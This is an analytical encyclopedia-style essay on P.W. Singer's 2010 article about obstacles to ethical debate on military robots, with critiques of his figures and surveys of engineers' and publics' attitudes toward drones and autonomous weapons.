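# P.W. Singer's "The Ethics of Killer Applications" (2010)

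## Singer, Wired for War and the argument of the article

*The Ethics of Killer Applications* (2010) is a fourteen-page article by the American political scientist P.W. Singer, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Singer asks why people find it so hard to discuss the ethics of armed robots, cyberattacks and chemically enhanced soldiers, without trying to settle whether they are right or wrong. He names seven obstacles, including academic jargon and research funding. He wrote the article while the United States was using thousands of remotely operated machines in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he took much of his material from interviews for *Wired for War*, his 2009 book on military robots.

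### Singer and the robots of the Iraq war

In 2010 Singer directed the 21st Century Defense Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He had a doctorate in government from Harvard and had worked for the Defense Department's Balkans Task Force, according to a biography from the Naval Postgraduate School. His earlier books were about changes in who fights wars. *Corporate Warriors* (2003) covered private military firms, and *Children at War* covered child soldiers. He is not Peter Singer, the moral philosopher at Princeton. After a Huffington Post writer confused the two, the law professor Kenneth Anderson wrote a post titled *Peter Singer Is Not Peter Singer* (2012).

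An unmanned system is a military vehicle or aircraft with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or it partly directs itself. A drone is an unmanned aircraft. At the launch of his book, recorded in Brookings' *Wired for War* (2009), Singer said that US forces had gone into Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots, and that the American inventory had since grown to 5,300 drones and 12,000 ground robots. His figure for ground robots matches the highest estimate in *Killing Made Easy* (2012), in which the British roboticist Noel Sharkey gave a range of 6,000 to 12,000, up from 150 in 2004, so even the lowest estimate is a fortyfold rise in a few years.

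Bomb-disposal teams sent the PackBot, a 42-pound vehicle with a mechanical arm and a camera, toward roadside bombs so that no soldier had to approach them. SWORDS was a miniature remote-controlled tank that could carry a machine gun. Crews in Nevada flew Predator drones armed with Hellfire missiles over Iraq and then drove home. A person still decided whether to fire. Singer was looking ahead to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. He told an audience at the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, that he had come across four Pentagon research projects on them (Carnegie Council's *Wired for War* (2009) is the transcript).

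### The book and its reviewers

Singer told the same audience that he had set out to collect the stories of everyone involved. He met robot scientists and the science fiction writers who inspired them, nineteen-year-old drone pilots and four-star generals, staff of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, Iraqi insurgents, and journalists in Pakistan and Lebanon. The resulting book has about 500 pages in two parts. The first, "The Change We Are Creating", catalogues machines and the people who build them. The second, "What Change Is Creating for Us", covers the effects on politics, law and the experience of soldiers.

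Singer worried most that robots would make wars easier to start. He argued that Americans had already given up the draft, declarations of war and war bonds, and that voters would have one less reason to object once machines took soldiers' place in danger. A former assistant secretary of defense under Reagan told him to expect "more Kosovos and less Iraqs", meaning more interventions from a safe distance and fewer invasions. Singer also argued that the international laws of war were lagging behind. They rest mainly on the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which he joked were old enough to qualify for Medicare. He saw two senior people at Human Rights Watch argue over whether the Conventions or the Prime Directive from *Star Trek* offered better guidance. He did not expect the American lead to last, because 43 other countries were working on military robots and a hobbyist could spend about $1,000 to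 build a drone comparable to the hand-launched Raven used by US soldiers.

Reviewers agreed that the book's two halves hardly belonged together. Major Franklin D. Rosenblatt, whose review for military lawyers was also titled *Wired for War*, thought they could have been separate books. He thought the second half was where the book really excelled, called the whole a "masterpiece", and predicted that it would be just as relevant fifteen years later.

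Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at George Mason University, was much harder on *Wired for War* in *American Scientist* (2009). He wrote that for the first 180 pages Singer acts as "a sort of curbside barker for the military robotics community". He admired the second half and wanted senior Pentagon officials to read the chapter on ethics and law, but he thought Singer too trusting even there. Singer repeated the claim that a heat ray does its targets no permanent harm, although much of the research behind it was classified. He also praised drones for spotting a "bad guy" slipping out of the back of a house, without asking how an operator thousands of miles away could tell an insurgent from a frightened neighbor. Gusterson blamed the choice of interviewees. He called the book "largely an insider's critique", with too few critics from outside the military and robotics, and noted that its chapter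 on roboticists who refuse military money was the shortest. He compared it to a book on the ethics of nuclear weapons whose author had never spoken to the Union of Concerned Scientists or the Pugwash movement, two groups of scientists critical of the arms race.

That is a little unfair as a description of the people Singer met, since his list includes humanitarian lawyers and insurgents. The complaint fits the 2010 article better. Its notes record four interviews or meetings, with an executive of a virtual-world company, a robotics professor, a foundation's grant officer, and an official of the US military's Joint Special Operations Command. None of the four campaigned against new weapons or lived under drones, although Singer also quotes a Lebanese newspaper editor who despised them.

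Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who had written a book on building morality into machines, wrote to the *Wilson Quarterly* that Singer's article "Robots at War" contributed to a discussion "that is long overdue" (the Moral Machines blog, *Responses to "Robots at War" in Wilson Quarterly*, 2009). Vivek Kanwar reviewed *Wired for War* and three other books in an essay on the law of war, and concluded that the legal concern is the gradual removal of humans from the battlefield more than the arrival of robots on it. The same blog posted his abstract, which is among the entries under *NY TImes piece on Military Robotics* (2010).

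### From Annapolis to the journal

The article belongs to a special issue that originated at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis. The Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership assigned its research fellows the topic of ethics and emerging military technologies for the fiscal year 2010. It ended the year with a conference on April 22 and 23, 2010, attended by scholars, officials and people from industry. Congressional Digest's *Ethical Ramifications of New Military Technologies* (2013) lists the conference's subjects as unmanned systems, soldier enhancements, non-lethal weapons and cyber-warfare.

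The *Journal of Military Ethics* took up the same subjects in its fourth issue of that year. George Lucas argued in the introduction, *Postmodern War* (2010), that the new technologies might make war the path of least resistance but also make it less indiscriminate. Singer's article comes directly after the introduction. The issue ends with the conference's findings, Barrett's *Executive Summary and Command Brief* (2010), which the Stockdale Center had prepared for the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps.

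It is uncertain whether Singer spoke at the conference. *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010), an announcement from Arizona State University, names only the university's panelist, the writer Joel Garreau, and Singer does not mention the event in his article. He did have ties to the organizers. The Stockdale Center had invited him to give its annual ethics lecture the year before, and he and the Center's research director, Edward Barrett, both testified at a House hearing on drones in March 2010, a month before the conference.

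Routledge later reprinted the article in *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, a collection drawn from the journal. It again follows the introduction, and the publisher dates the chapter to 2014.

### Giants and infants

In the software trade, a killer application is a program so useful that people buy a machine to run it. Singer used the phrase mostly as a pun in his 2009 talks, since robots with missiles literally kill. In the article, he defines a killer application as a technology that fundamentally upsets an existing arrangement and so forces people to face new questions of right and wrong. Gunpowder, the printing press, the steam engine and the atomic bomb all qualify. "Network-centric warfare", the linking of forces through computer networks that the Pentagon embraced under Donald Rumsfeld, does not qualify, because in Singer's view it changed far less than its promoters promised.

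This definition shifts attention from what is possible to what is proper. Engineers have already shown that an aircraft can strike a target 7,000 miles from its crew. Singer thinks questions about what is proper, such as who bears responsibility when the strike kills the wrong people, are harder and more important. His business example, the iPod, meets only half of his definition, because it transformed the way people bought music but raised few moral concerns. The submarine meets both halves. In 1914 the British Admiralty held that nobody would use submarines in a blockade, but navies soon did. Governments disagreed about what the laws of war allowed, and according to Singer that dispute brought the United States into the First World War.

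For the gap between the two kinds of question Singer borrows a line from General Omar Bradley, who said in a speech in November 1948: "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants." Singer then gives seven reasons, which he also calls "sins", why the infants have been so slow to grow up:

1. Engineers and ethicists work in separate fields, and each group finds the other's language forbidding.
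2. Real war is messier than a laboratory or a seminar room, and enemies exploit the very rules that designers hope to program.
3. Money influences who gets to speak and what researchers study.
4. Cultures differ over which technologies and which ways of fighting are acceptable.
5. New weapons put distance, in space and in time, between a human decision and its effect, while law falls further behind technology.
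6. Many people suspect that ethics is useless or a hindrance in war.
7. People fear advanced technology as if it were magic, and a growing number distrust science itself.

Singer does not rank the obstacles, and not all of them answer the question in his subtitle. Money, contempt for ethics and the separation between fields keep people from talking. The mess of war and the distance between decision and effect make the problems hard even for people who talk about them every day. A professional code for roboticists might help people talk about the problems without making the problems themselves easier. Singer concludes briefly that people must admit the obstacles and overcome them soon, because the pace of change is making it harder for law and ethics to keep up.

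Much of the article comes from *Wired for War*, including the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers's account of how military funding changes a career and Rodney Brooks's remark that Americans would find companion robots "too artificial and icky". Singer had also been saying in public that robotics had no code of ethics like medicine's and, unlike genetics, had not begun to make a habit of studying its own consequences (quoted in Brandeis University's *Is It Ethical to Use Robots in War?*). In the book he asked what robots do to war, but in the article he asks why people fail to debate it, which takes him beyond robots to cyber-security, genetics and the enhancement of soldiers.

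The new evidence dates from after the book's launch in January 2009. It includes an October 2009 survey of leading figures in the robotics industry, interviews from March 2009 and March 2010, a meeting at a foundation in April 2010 and an audience question at a panel that spring. Apart from the survey, the evidence is mostly anecdotes from Singer's working life. They vividly illustrate the obstacles he describes but cannot show how common those obstacles are.

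### The billionfold claim

Singer argues that matters are worse now than in Bradley's time because breakthroughs come faster. He writes that a generation used to pass without one that changed how people fought or worked, that by the late 1800s one came every decade or so, and that today they arrive in waves. He offers no count, and his nineteenth-century rate looks too low: the telephone, the practical light bulb, the Maxim machine gun, the petrol car and radio all appeared between 1876 and 1896. His main evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of a chip doubles at a regular interval, which he puts at about 18 months. If that holds for another 25 years, he writes, technologies will be "a billion times more powerful in their computing".

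Singer's premise of a doubling every 18 months gives 16.7 doublings in 25 years, which is an increase of about 104,000 times, not the billionfold increase he predicts. A billionfold increase would take almost 30 doublings, or about 45 years.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 25 years | Growth in 25 years | Time to a billionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (the 2010 article) | 16.7 | about 104,000 times | 45 years |
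| 24 months (the 2009 talks) | 12.5 | about 5,800 times | 60 years |
| 10 months (what the claim requires) | 30 | about 1.1 billion times | 25 years |

Singer had already given the erroneous figure of a billion at Brookings in January 2009 and at the Carnegie Council two weeks later, so it was not a hasty slip in the article. In both talks he derived it from doublings every two years and stressed that he meant a billion literally. The article adds a more cautious estimate, that even 1 percent of the historical improvement would make technology ten million times more powerful. In his manuscript, *The Ethics Of Killer Apps*, the fraction was one thousandth and the result a million. Singer therefore revised the cautious estimate before publication but kept the billion. Both versions of the cautious estimate are still larger than what doublings every 18 months would produce.

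Another exponential trend from the book did not hold over the next three years. Rosenblatt's review repeats the book's claim that the number of robots was doubling every nine months. At that rate, the American fleet would have grown about sixteenfold between early 2009 and early 2012. Singer's *Robot Ethics Won't Clean Up Combat* (2012) gives more than 7,000 drones, up by about a third, and 12,000 ground robots, unchanged. These figures don't measure progress in chips, but they show that military hardware need not multiply as fast as the computing inside it.

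Little of Singer's argument depends on the billionfold increase. Of the seven obstacles, only distance involves it. Engineers and philosophers would still misunderstand each other, and donors would still have their preferences, if chips never improved again. Even for distance, Singer needs only the claim that technology changes faster than law. A treaty that nobody revises will fall behind any technology that changes at all, so a hundred-thousandfold increase would support his point as well as a billionfold one.

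The deeper problem is that computing power is the wrong measure. Singer defines a killer application by the questions a technology forces on people, and those questions do not double every 18 months. Hanging a missile on a surveillance drone raised several new moral questions without any leap in computing, while a much faster chip may raise none. Bradley saw the gap in 1948, and the submarine opened one in 1914, long before anyone had stated Moore's law. Without the billion, Singer loses his measure of how quickly the gap is widening, and his closing pages lose some of their urgency.

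### The follow-up in Nature and the scholarly response

Singer took the argument to working scientists in 2011 with an article in the journal *Nature*, which Brookings presents as *Military Robotics and Ethics*. He opens with new cases from the preceding year: a president who argued that his nation was not at war because only its robotic weapons were fighting, an arms control meeting that tried forlornly to ban armed autonomous robots, and thieves who used tiny robotic helicopters in a jewelry heist. He adds that killer applications often begin in the military and spread beyond their intended use, as when research for the atomic bomb opened new areas of physics and changed the energy industry. He also returns to Bradley's comparison of giants and infants. Here Singer introduces it by saying that technology is outrunning the ethical and policy response to it, without saying how many times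 faster it is moving, and his argument can support the claim in that form.

Scholars have written little in direct reply to the 2010 article. The Routledge collection includes a response to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's case for ethical autonomy in unmanned systems and another to Randall Dipert's article on cyberwarfare, but none to Singer. Arkin and Dipert had each taken a position on a particular kind of weapon or warfare, which gave critics something to oppose. Singer had diagnosed the debate itself, and nobody seems to have tested his diagnosis as a whole. An open textbook on the ethics of information technology summarizes his conclusions in its appendix *Military technology* to introduce the subject.

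## Engineers, ethicists and money: interviews, surveys and funding records

Two of Singer's seven obstacles, money and the separation between engineers and ethicists, concern the professions. There is better evidence on both than his anecdotes. Several teams have surveyed engineers about military work, and another has examined thousands of Pentagon calls for research proposals.

### The philosopher's hat

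Singer compares moving between academic fields to entering a foreign country, where visitors can't follow even the vocabulary. He gives the comic example of a company that ran a virtual world and caught someone stealing its users' virtual currency and converting it into real money abroad. The company documented the hack and reported it to the FBI, whose agent asked, "So, um, this is on the Internet right?" Singer thinks philosophers dread discussing the design parameters of a combat drone, while the drone's designers dread discussing ethics with people trained in it. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh told him in 2006 that talking about ethics "requires me to put on a philosopher's hat, which I don't have". Singer concludes that both groups therefore tend to stay within their own fields.

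Nourbakhsh is an odd example of engineers' silence about ethics, though. He found the subject difficult, but he still pushed for a debate about the ethics of robotics, including the ethics of the people who build the robots. He also turned down Pentagon money and is one of the people Singer calls refuseniks, robotics researchers who decline military funding. In the TechRadar interview *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'*, Singer explained that the refuseniks had in mind the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then regretted it for the rest of their lives.

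Singer gives better examples of indifference. After he spoke at a leading engineering school, a professor emailed to scold him for "troubling" the students by asking them to consider the ethics of their work. He also told his audience at the Carnegie Council about a scientist working on robots for the Pentagon who saw no real ethical or legal issue unless a machine repeatedly killed the wrong people, and then "it's just a product recall issue". A course in moral philosophy might help someone in Nourbakhsh's position, but it would do little for these two, because they lacked interest more than vocabulary.

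Singer lists six questions that a robotics student might face:

- Whose money is it ethical to accept?
- Which features, such as weapons or autonomy, should a designer build in or leave out?
- Who may buy and use the machine?
- What training or license do its users need?
- Who is responsible when it harms someone?
- Who owns the information it gathers?

In 2010, Singer writes, the student had no professional code to consult.

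Singer's model for closing the gap is the Human Genome Project, whose scientists, he says, set aside 5 percent of their annual budget for the ethical, legal and social implications of their work. The two government agencies that ran the American project spent between 3 and 5 percent a year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues*. Singer also gives the scientists too much of the credit, because Congress made the spending compulsory. The National Human Genome Research Institute must still spend at least 5 percent of its budget for outside research this way, which came to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

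### Asking the roboticists

Singer's only statistic on the disconnected fields comes from a survey that Kendall Haven released at a trade show in San Diego in October 2009. Haven asked the "top 25 stakeholders" in robotics, from a list drawn up by the industry's trade association, whether they foresaw "any social, ethical, or moral problems" from the continued development of unmanned systems. Sixty percent said no, which is 15 people if all 25 answered. Singer calls this an "ostrich attitude", but the question measures what people believe about the technology, not whether they avoid the subject, so some of those who said no may have thought about it and disagreed with him.

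Three larger surveys give a very different impression of what engineers think. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reported robotics researchers' views on armed robots. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Aiken, Kagan and Page's *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020) surveyed AI staff at American companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

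| Survey | Who answered | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Haven, 2009 | At most 25 industry stakeholders | The trade association identified them |
| Moshkina and Arkin, 2007 | 234 people with experience of robotics research | They volunteered after seeing notices in newsletters, at conferences and in the press |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences | 17 percent of 3,030 people answered an email |
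| Aiken and colleagues, 2020 | 160 AI professionals in US technology hubs | 4 percent of about 4,000 people answered an email |

Moshkina and Arkin finished collecting answers two years before Haven's survey came out. Of the roboticists they surveyed, 93 percent had a positive attitude toward robots and 81 percent saw saving soldiers' lives as a significant benefit of military robots. Yet 67 percent thought that robots would make wars easier to start, while 5 percent thought the opposite, and 69 percent considered the risk to civilians a significant concern. They judged their own profession harshly on one of Singer's six questions, with 71 percent holding the designer of an autonomous robot significantly responsible if it killed someone in error. People with strong views were probably more likely to volunteer, so these percentages don't describe roboticists in general, but they do show that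 Haven's 15 can't represent the field.

The same survey drew responses from 517 people, including roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and members of the general public, but 87 of them left too much blank. The largest group of those 87, about 37 people (43 percent of the 87 and 7 percent of all respondents), stopped at the questions about where it would be acceptable to use soldiers and lethal robots. Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with the subject. Aiken and colleagues looked for similar avoidance by removing the references to national security from some of their invitations, and the response rate hardly changed.

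Zhang and colleagues found that 58 percent of their respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for military logistics. If their own organization began working on such weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, which is roughly the discussion Singer thought engineers were avoiding.

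The CSET respondents seem much friendlier to the military. Asked about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative. Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, reported that RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, likewise found no unbridgeable gap between Silicon Valley and the Defense Department. Most of the difference is probably due to the questions, since Zhang and colleagues asked about autonomous weapons, while CSET asked about defense projects of any kind. Even CSET's respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones.

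These surveys make it unlikely that most engineers see nothing to discuss. But a person who gives an opinion anonymously to a stranger may never mention it to a manager, so Singer could be right that engineers stay silent but wrong that they are indifferent. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, includes a question better suited to this problem. From four statements about military work, ranging from having no concern to refusing to apply to any company with military contracts, students pick the one closest to their own view and then the one they think most job-seeking graduates would pick. Comparing the two answers can reveal students who object but believe that nobody else does, which gives them a good reason to keep quiet.

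### Who speaks, what they study and what they become

Singer writes that perhaps nothing matters more than money in deciding who gets to talk and what gets worked on. His evidence is about three different effects.

Donors can influence which speakers an institution hosts. The day before Singer was due to lecture at the Naval Academy's ethics center, the center received a letter from the head of a private military firm, who called Singer "evil" and "unethical" and urged it to withdraw the invitation. According to US military reports, the firm's employees had been involved in the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and Singer had argued in the *Washington Post* in 2004 that its contractors should be held to the same standards as soldiers. The Academy had been courting the man as a donor, and Singer says this was the only reason anyone took the letter seriously. The center looked into the complaint,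 found no merit in it and let Singer speak. He is sure that many other institutions would have given in. He may be right, but institutions that drop a speaker rarely announce it, so nobody can say how many would.

Donors also influence what scholars study. In April 2010 an officer of a large foundation told Singer that its board "had not yet decided whether cyber issues were important or not" and might know in three or four years. Singer infers that a scholar who needs grants to win tenure does better to start new projects on old problems. He said at the Carnegie Council that "not a single foundation wanted anything to do with" *Wired for War*, and that his books on military contractors and child soldiers had fared no better. All three books were published, but it is harder to count the books that other people gave up for lack of a grant.

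The most interesting of the three effects is on researchers. Singer quotes a passage from his book in which Benjamin Kuipers, then a computer scientist at the University of Texas, describes what had happened to several colleagues. A researcher takes military money for a project that is completely fine. When the grant comes up for renewal, with students depending on it, the program officer offers to fund the same work if the proposal uses a military example. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but the lab can continue if it works on applications the military needs. Later the researcher has to visit commanders and persuade them that the invention will help in the field. After a decade or two, Kuipers says, "you have become a different person" and think your younger self was naive.

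The story is persuasive because no single step in it is outrageous, but it is secondhand. Kuipers, who later wrote the essay *Why don't I take military funding?*, watched these careers from outside, and his colleagues might say that they had learned something about national defense. Singer thus relies on a refusenik for each of the two obstacles. Refusing can be expensive. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare*, published by Ethics & International Affairs, the philosopher said that military programs pay for the vast majority of cutting-edge robotics research, though he gave no figures.

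### What the Pentagon asks for

Kuipers's account can be compared with the Pentagon's own documents. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023. They searched the collection by computer, then read a selection closely. They focused mainly on calls for "basic research", which supposedly has no particular use in view and which many academics consider morally safer than applied research.

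Several of these calls closely resemble the steps Kuipers describes. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research, but requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs" and expresses hope for lasting relationships between professors and the department. An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges mentions aiming artillery as a possible use of basic research on laser sensing. Another, on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", funds a core of basic research and offers an "Enhanced Program" in which the same researchers can move on to applied work.

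Universities also classify research loosely. Carnegie Mellon, where Nourbakhsh taught, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. Widder and colleagues note that Carnegie Mellon's computer science school counted an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had not mounted weapons on it.

Calls for proposals show what a funder wants, but not which projects it paid for or whether any researcher changed course to get the money. Widder and colleagues, who are open about their opposition to militarism, describe their reading of the calls as indicative rather than comprehensive. Researchers also influenced the Pentagon. Techniques such as generative adversarial networks, in which two programs train by competing, appeared in its calls shortly after they became popular in universities.

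CSET's survey fits Kuipers's story but doesn't prove it. People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were more positive about such work, especially if they had been on a Pentagon project themselves. The work may have changed their minds, as Kuipers would expect, or people who already liked the military may have taken the jobs. The survey questioned people only once, and separating the two explanations would require following the same people for years. Respondents were also more willing to take Pentagon money if it paid only for basic research, though if Widder and colleagues are right, that condition protects them less than they think.

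The same department has paid for a good deal of the ethical debate, apparently without suppressing criticism. The US military hosted the 2010 conference in Annapolis, and the Army funded Moshkina and Arkin's survey. The Pentagon's Minerva program for social science helped to fund the survey by Zhang and colleagues, whose respondents trusted the American military much less than the public did. The Office of Naval Research sponsored *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), which pointed out that the Pentagon's 25-year plan for unmanned systems, published in 2007, did not contain the word "ethics".

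The funding may have had a subtler influence on which question Lin and colleagues chose to address. They say that they want to guide research on military robots responsibly, not to limit it, and to head off a public backlash that might stall it. A sponsor developing such robots would naturally prefer the question of how to guide that research to the question of whether to build the robots at all. But Lin and colleagues may well have held this view before the Navy paid them anything, and readers can't tell from a finished paper whether the view or the funding came first.

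### Codes and company rules

A robotics student now has more ethical guidance than in 2010. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main professional body in the field, started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Also in 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, began requiring a statement of each paper's likely impact and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. These rules are weaker than medicine's because roboticists are not licensed, so they cannot lose a license for breaking their profession's code as doctors can.

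Companies also wrote their own rules, and Google's came from a staff revolt. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to develop software that recognizes objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and announced that it would not support the use of AI in weapons. The signers had argued publicly about military ethics without being philosophers, and at some risk to their pay. Similar protests at Microsoft over a cloud computing contract failed, and the company won the contract in 2019.

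Google removed its pledge from its published principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Managers can delete a rule like this as well as write it, but the genome program's 5 percent rests on an act of Congress and has outlived the project that gave rise to it. Other firms seem to treat military ethics as a matter of degree. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with people at companies that might sell AI to the Pentagon. Nearly all of them brought up ethics, and most worried more the closer a use came to killing, but none described military use as a deal-breaker. These firms were considering the Pentagon as a customer, and they might have been less accommodating about a specific weapon.

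In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to give up its limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Most respondents sided with the company in SmarterX's *62% Say Anthropic Is Right to Defy the Pentagon on AI Safety*, an informal poll of 91 podcast listeners, though a self-selected audience of AI enthusiasts is a poor guide to what engineers think. The dispute fits only half of Singer's diagnosis. People were no longer avoiding the subject, since an engineering company and the military were arguing in public about which weapons are acceptable. Money still mattered, because the company stood to lose government contracts by holding to its position.

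## Culture and fear of technology: opinion surveys and experiments

Singer traces two of the obstacles he describes, differing cultures and the fear of technology as magic, to the wider public. His evidence for both is mainly anecdotal, and polls and experiments only partly support him.

### Efficient or cowardly

Singer writes that American media described the Predator drone as "efficient", "costless" and "cutting-edge", while the editor of Lebanon's leading newspaper called drones "cruel and cowardly". In Pakistan, "drone" had become a colloquial word in Urdu, and rock songs complained that America did not fight with honor. Singer thinks this harms the United States, because people on the receiving end see its efforts at precision "through a cloud of anger and misperceptions".

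Opinion on drone strikes doesn't follow cultural lines very well. HeraldNet's *Survey* reported on a Pew Research Center poll of 21 countries in which 62 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists, while majorities in 17 countries disapproved. In a later Pew poll, 39 of 44 countries opposed the strikes, and at least half the public supported them only in Israel, Kenya and the United States, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Western Europeans share most of the culture that Singer contrasts with Asia's, yet they opposed the strikes, as Pakistanis did. A simpler explanation is that only Americans were judging their own country's weapon.

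American approval may also depend on how pollsters word their questions. Good Authority, a political science site, pointed out that pollsters usually describe the strikes as targeting high-level terrorists, which critics of the strikes dispute.

### Rebels and friends

Singer's main example of a cultural difference is attitudes to robots. He writes that Western fiction has portrayed robots as servants who rise up against their masters since the 1921 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word, while Japanese fiction has portrayed them as heroes since the postwar comic *Astro Boy*. He attributes part of the difference to Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, in which rocks and trees can have spirits, so a robot can too. He adds that some Japanese factories give their robots Shinto rites.

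Before Singer published, researchers had compared Japanese and American attitudes and found much smaller differences than he describes. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire with 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". Americans were the least negative of the seven nationalities about interacting with robots, scoring 1.49 on a five-point scale against 1.75 for the Japanese. The two countries did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any part of the questionnaire. About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and only 59 were American, so the study can't rank whole nations, but it does give a reason to question the assumption that the Japanese are enthusiastic about robots.

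To avoid a sample of robot fans, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, emailed random samples of faculty at Indiana University and Osaka University. They analyzed responses from 479 American and 237 Japanese participants. Both groups preferred people to robots, and Japanese men's preference was only about half a point weaker than American men's on a seven-point scale.

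Since people may say what their culture expects of them, MacDorman and colleagues also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort images and words. Sorting faster when robots and weapons share a key than when people and weapons do indicates a stronger association between robots and weapons. Both nationalities showed this association, but it was stronger among the Americans, which is some evidence for Singer's view. But the two groups did not differ on a second test, which used pleasant and unpleasant words.

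Japanese researchers often told MacDorman's team that Shinto explained their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in spirits in objects. The religion may still have shaped attitudes over the centuries, as MacDorman and colleagues think. They also partly attribute the acceptance to Japanese companies retraining their workers when they brought in robots, while American companies more often dismissed theirs. Sabanovic (2014) describes critical studies suggesting that government and industry have promoted the idea of robots as part of Japanese culture. If so, Singer may have mistaken a successful publicity campaign for an ancient tradition.

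More recent polling on artificial intelligence gives Singer more support. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. This suggests that the two publics feel differently about new technology, though the question was about AI in general, not robots or weapons.

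### The surgeon who was never tried

To show that cultures differ over medicine too, Singer writes that the Japanese are often so horrified by organ transplants that they prosecuted their first heart-transplant surgeon for murder. In fact, prosecutors decided in September 1970 not to indict the surgeon, Juro Wada, because they had too little evidence, according to *Transplant in Japan* (1970), a news agency report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Wada had transplanted the heart of a drowned student into an 18-year-old in August 1968, and the patient died 83 days later. Six herbalists filed a criminal complaint that December.

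This common mistake also appears in *Challenges in advanced heart failure care in Japan*, a recent medical article, which states that Wada was charged with murder. Singer is right, though, that something unusual happened. The Japan Times' *Obituary Juro Wada* (2011) reports that other doctors who took organs from brain-dead donors repeatedly faced criminal complaints, which effectively stopped such transplants until a new law in 1997.

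It is less clear that culture was the cause. Critics asked whether the donor had really been brain-dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart, and those questions would have caused a scandal in any country. Many letters to Japanese newspapers defended Wada at first, and opinion turned against him only gradually. If the cause had been a deep cultural horror of transplants, opinion should have turned sooner.

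### South Korea and the sentry gun

Singer writes that arming an autonomous system is hugely controversial "to Western minds" but not in Korea. He says South Korea sent two robotic sniper rifles to Iraq in April 2004 with little public debate. Samsung also made a machine gun with two cameras and software that could identify and destroy moving human targets from 1.25 miles away, and advertised it in a commercial set to jazzy music.

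The market research company Ipsos later asked South Koreans how they felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war, in a question that distinguished these weapons from existing drones. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports the answers that 18,795 adults in those countries gave in late 2018. Ipsos asked the same question two years later. The results are in its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) and, for more countries, in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*.

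| Country | Support, 2018 | Oppose, 2018 | Oppose, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 15% | 74% | 65% |
| Japan | 14% | 48% | 59% |
| United States | 24% | 52% | 55% |
| India | 50% | 37% | 36% |

South Koreans were more opposed than Americans both times. Opponents gave similar reasons across countries. In 2018, 63 percent of opponents in South Korea, 65 percent in Japan and 70 percent in the United States said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Singer doesn't mention India, the only country in the table that fits his idea of a public at ease with autonomous weapons.

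Campaigners against the weapons paid for these polls, and the question's opening words about a United Nations review of "legal and moral implications" may have made people more likely to oppose them. But respondents in every country got the same question, so the wording can't easily explain why South Koreans opposed the weapons more than Americans did. The South Korean samples had only about 500 people, so a shift of a few points could be due to chance, but a gap of 22 points is too large for that.

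South Korean opinion could have changed between 2010 and 2018. But Singer's evidence for 2010 is that few South Koreans debated the weapons in public. It is strange to treat this as approval in an article about why people fail to discuss new weapons.

Singer argues that a culture's attitudes toward robots carry over into what it accepts in war. The Pew survey on AI makes this reasoning look even weaker, because it found South Koreans to be among the people least worried about AI in daily life. Large majorities of South Koreans nevertheless opposed autonomous weapons, so people who are comfortable with AI in daily life can evidently still object to letting it choose whom to kill.

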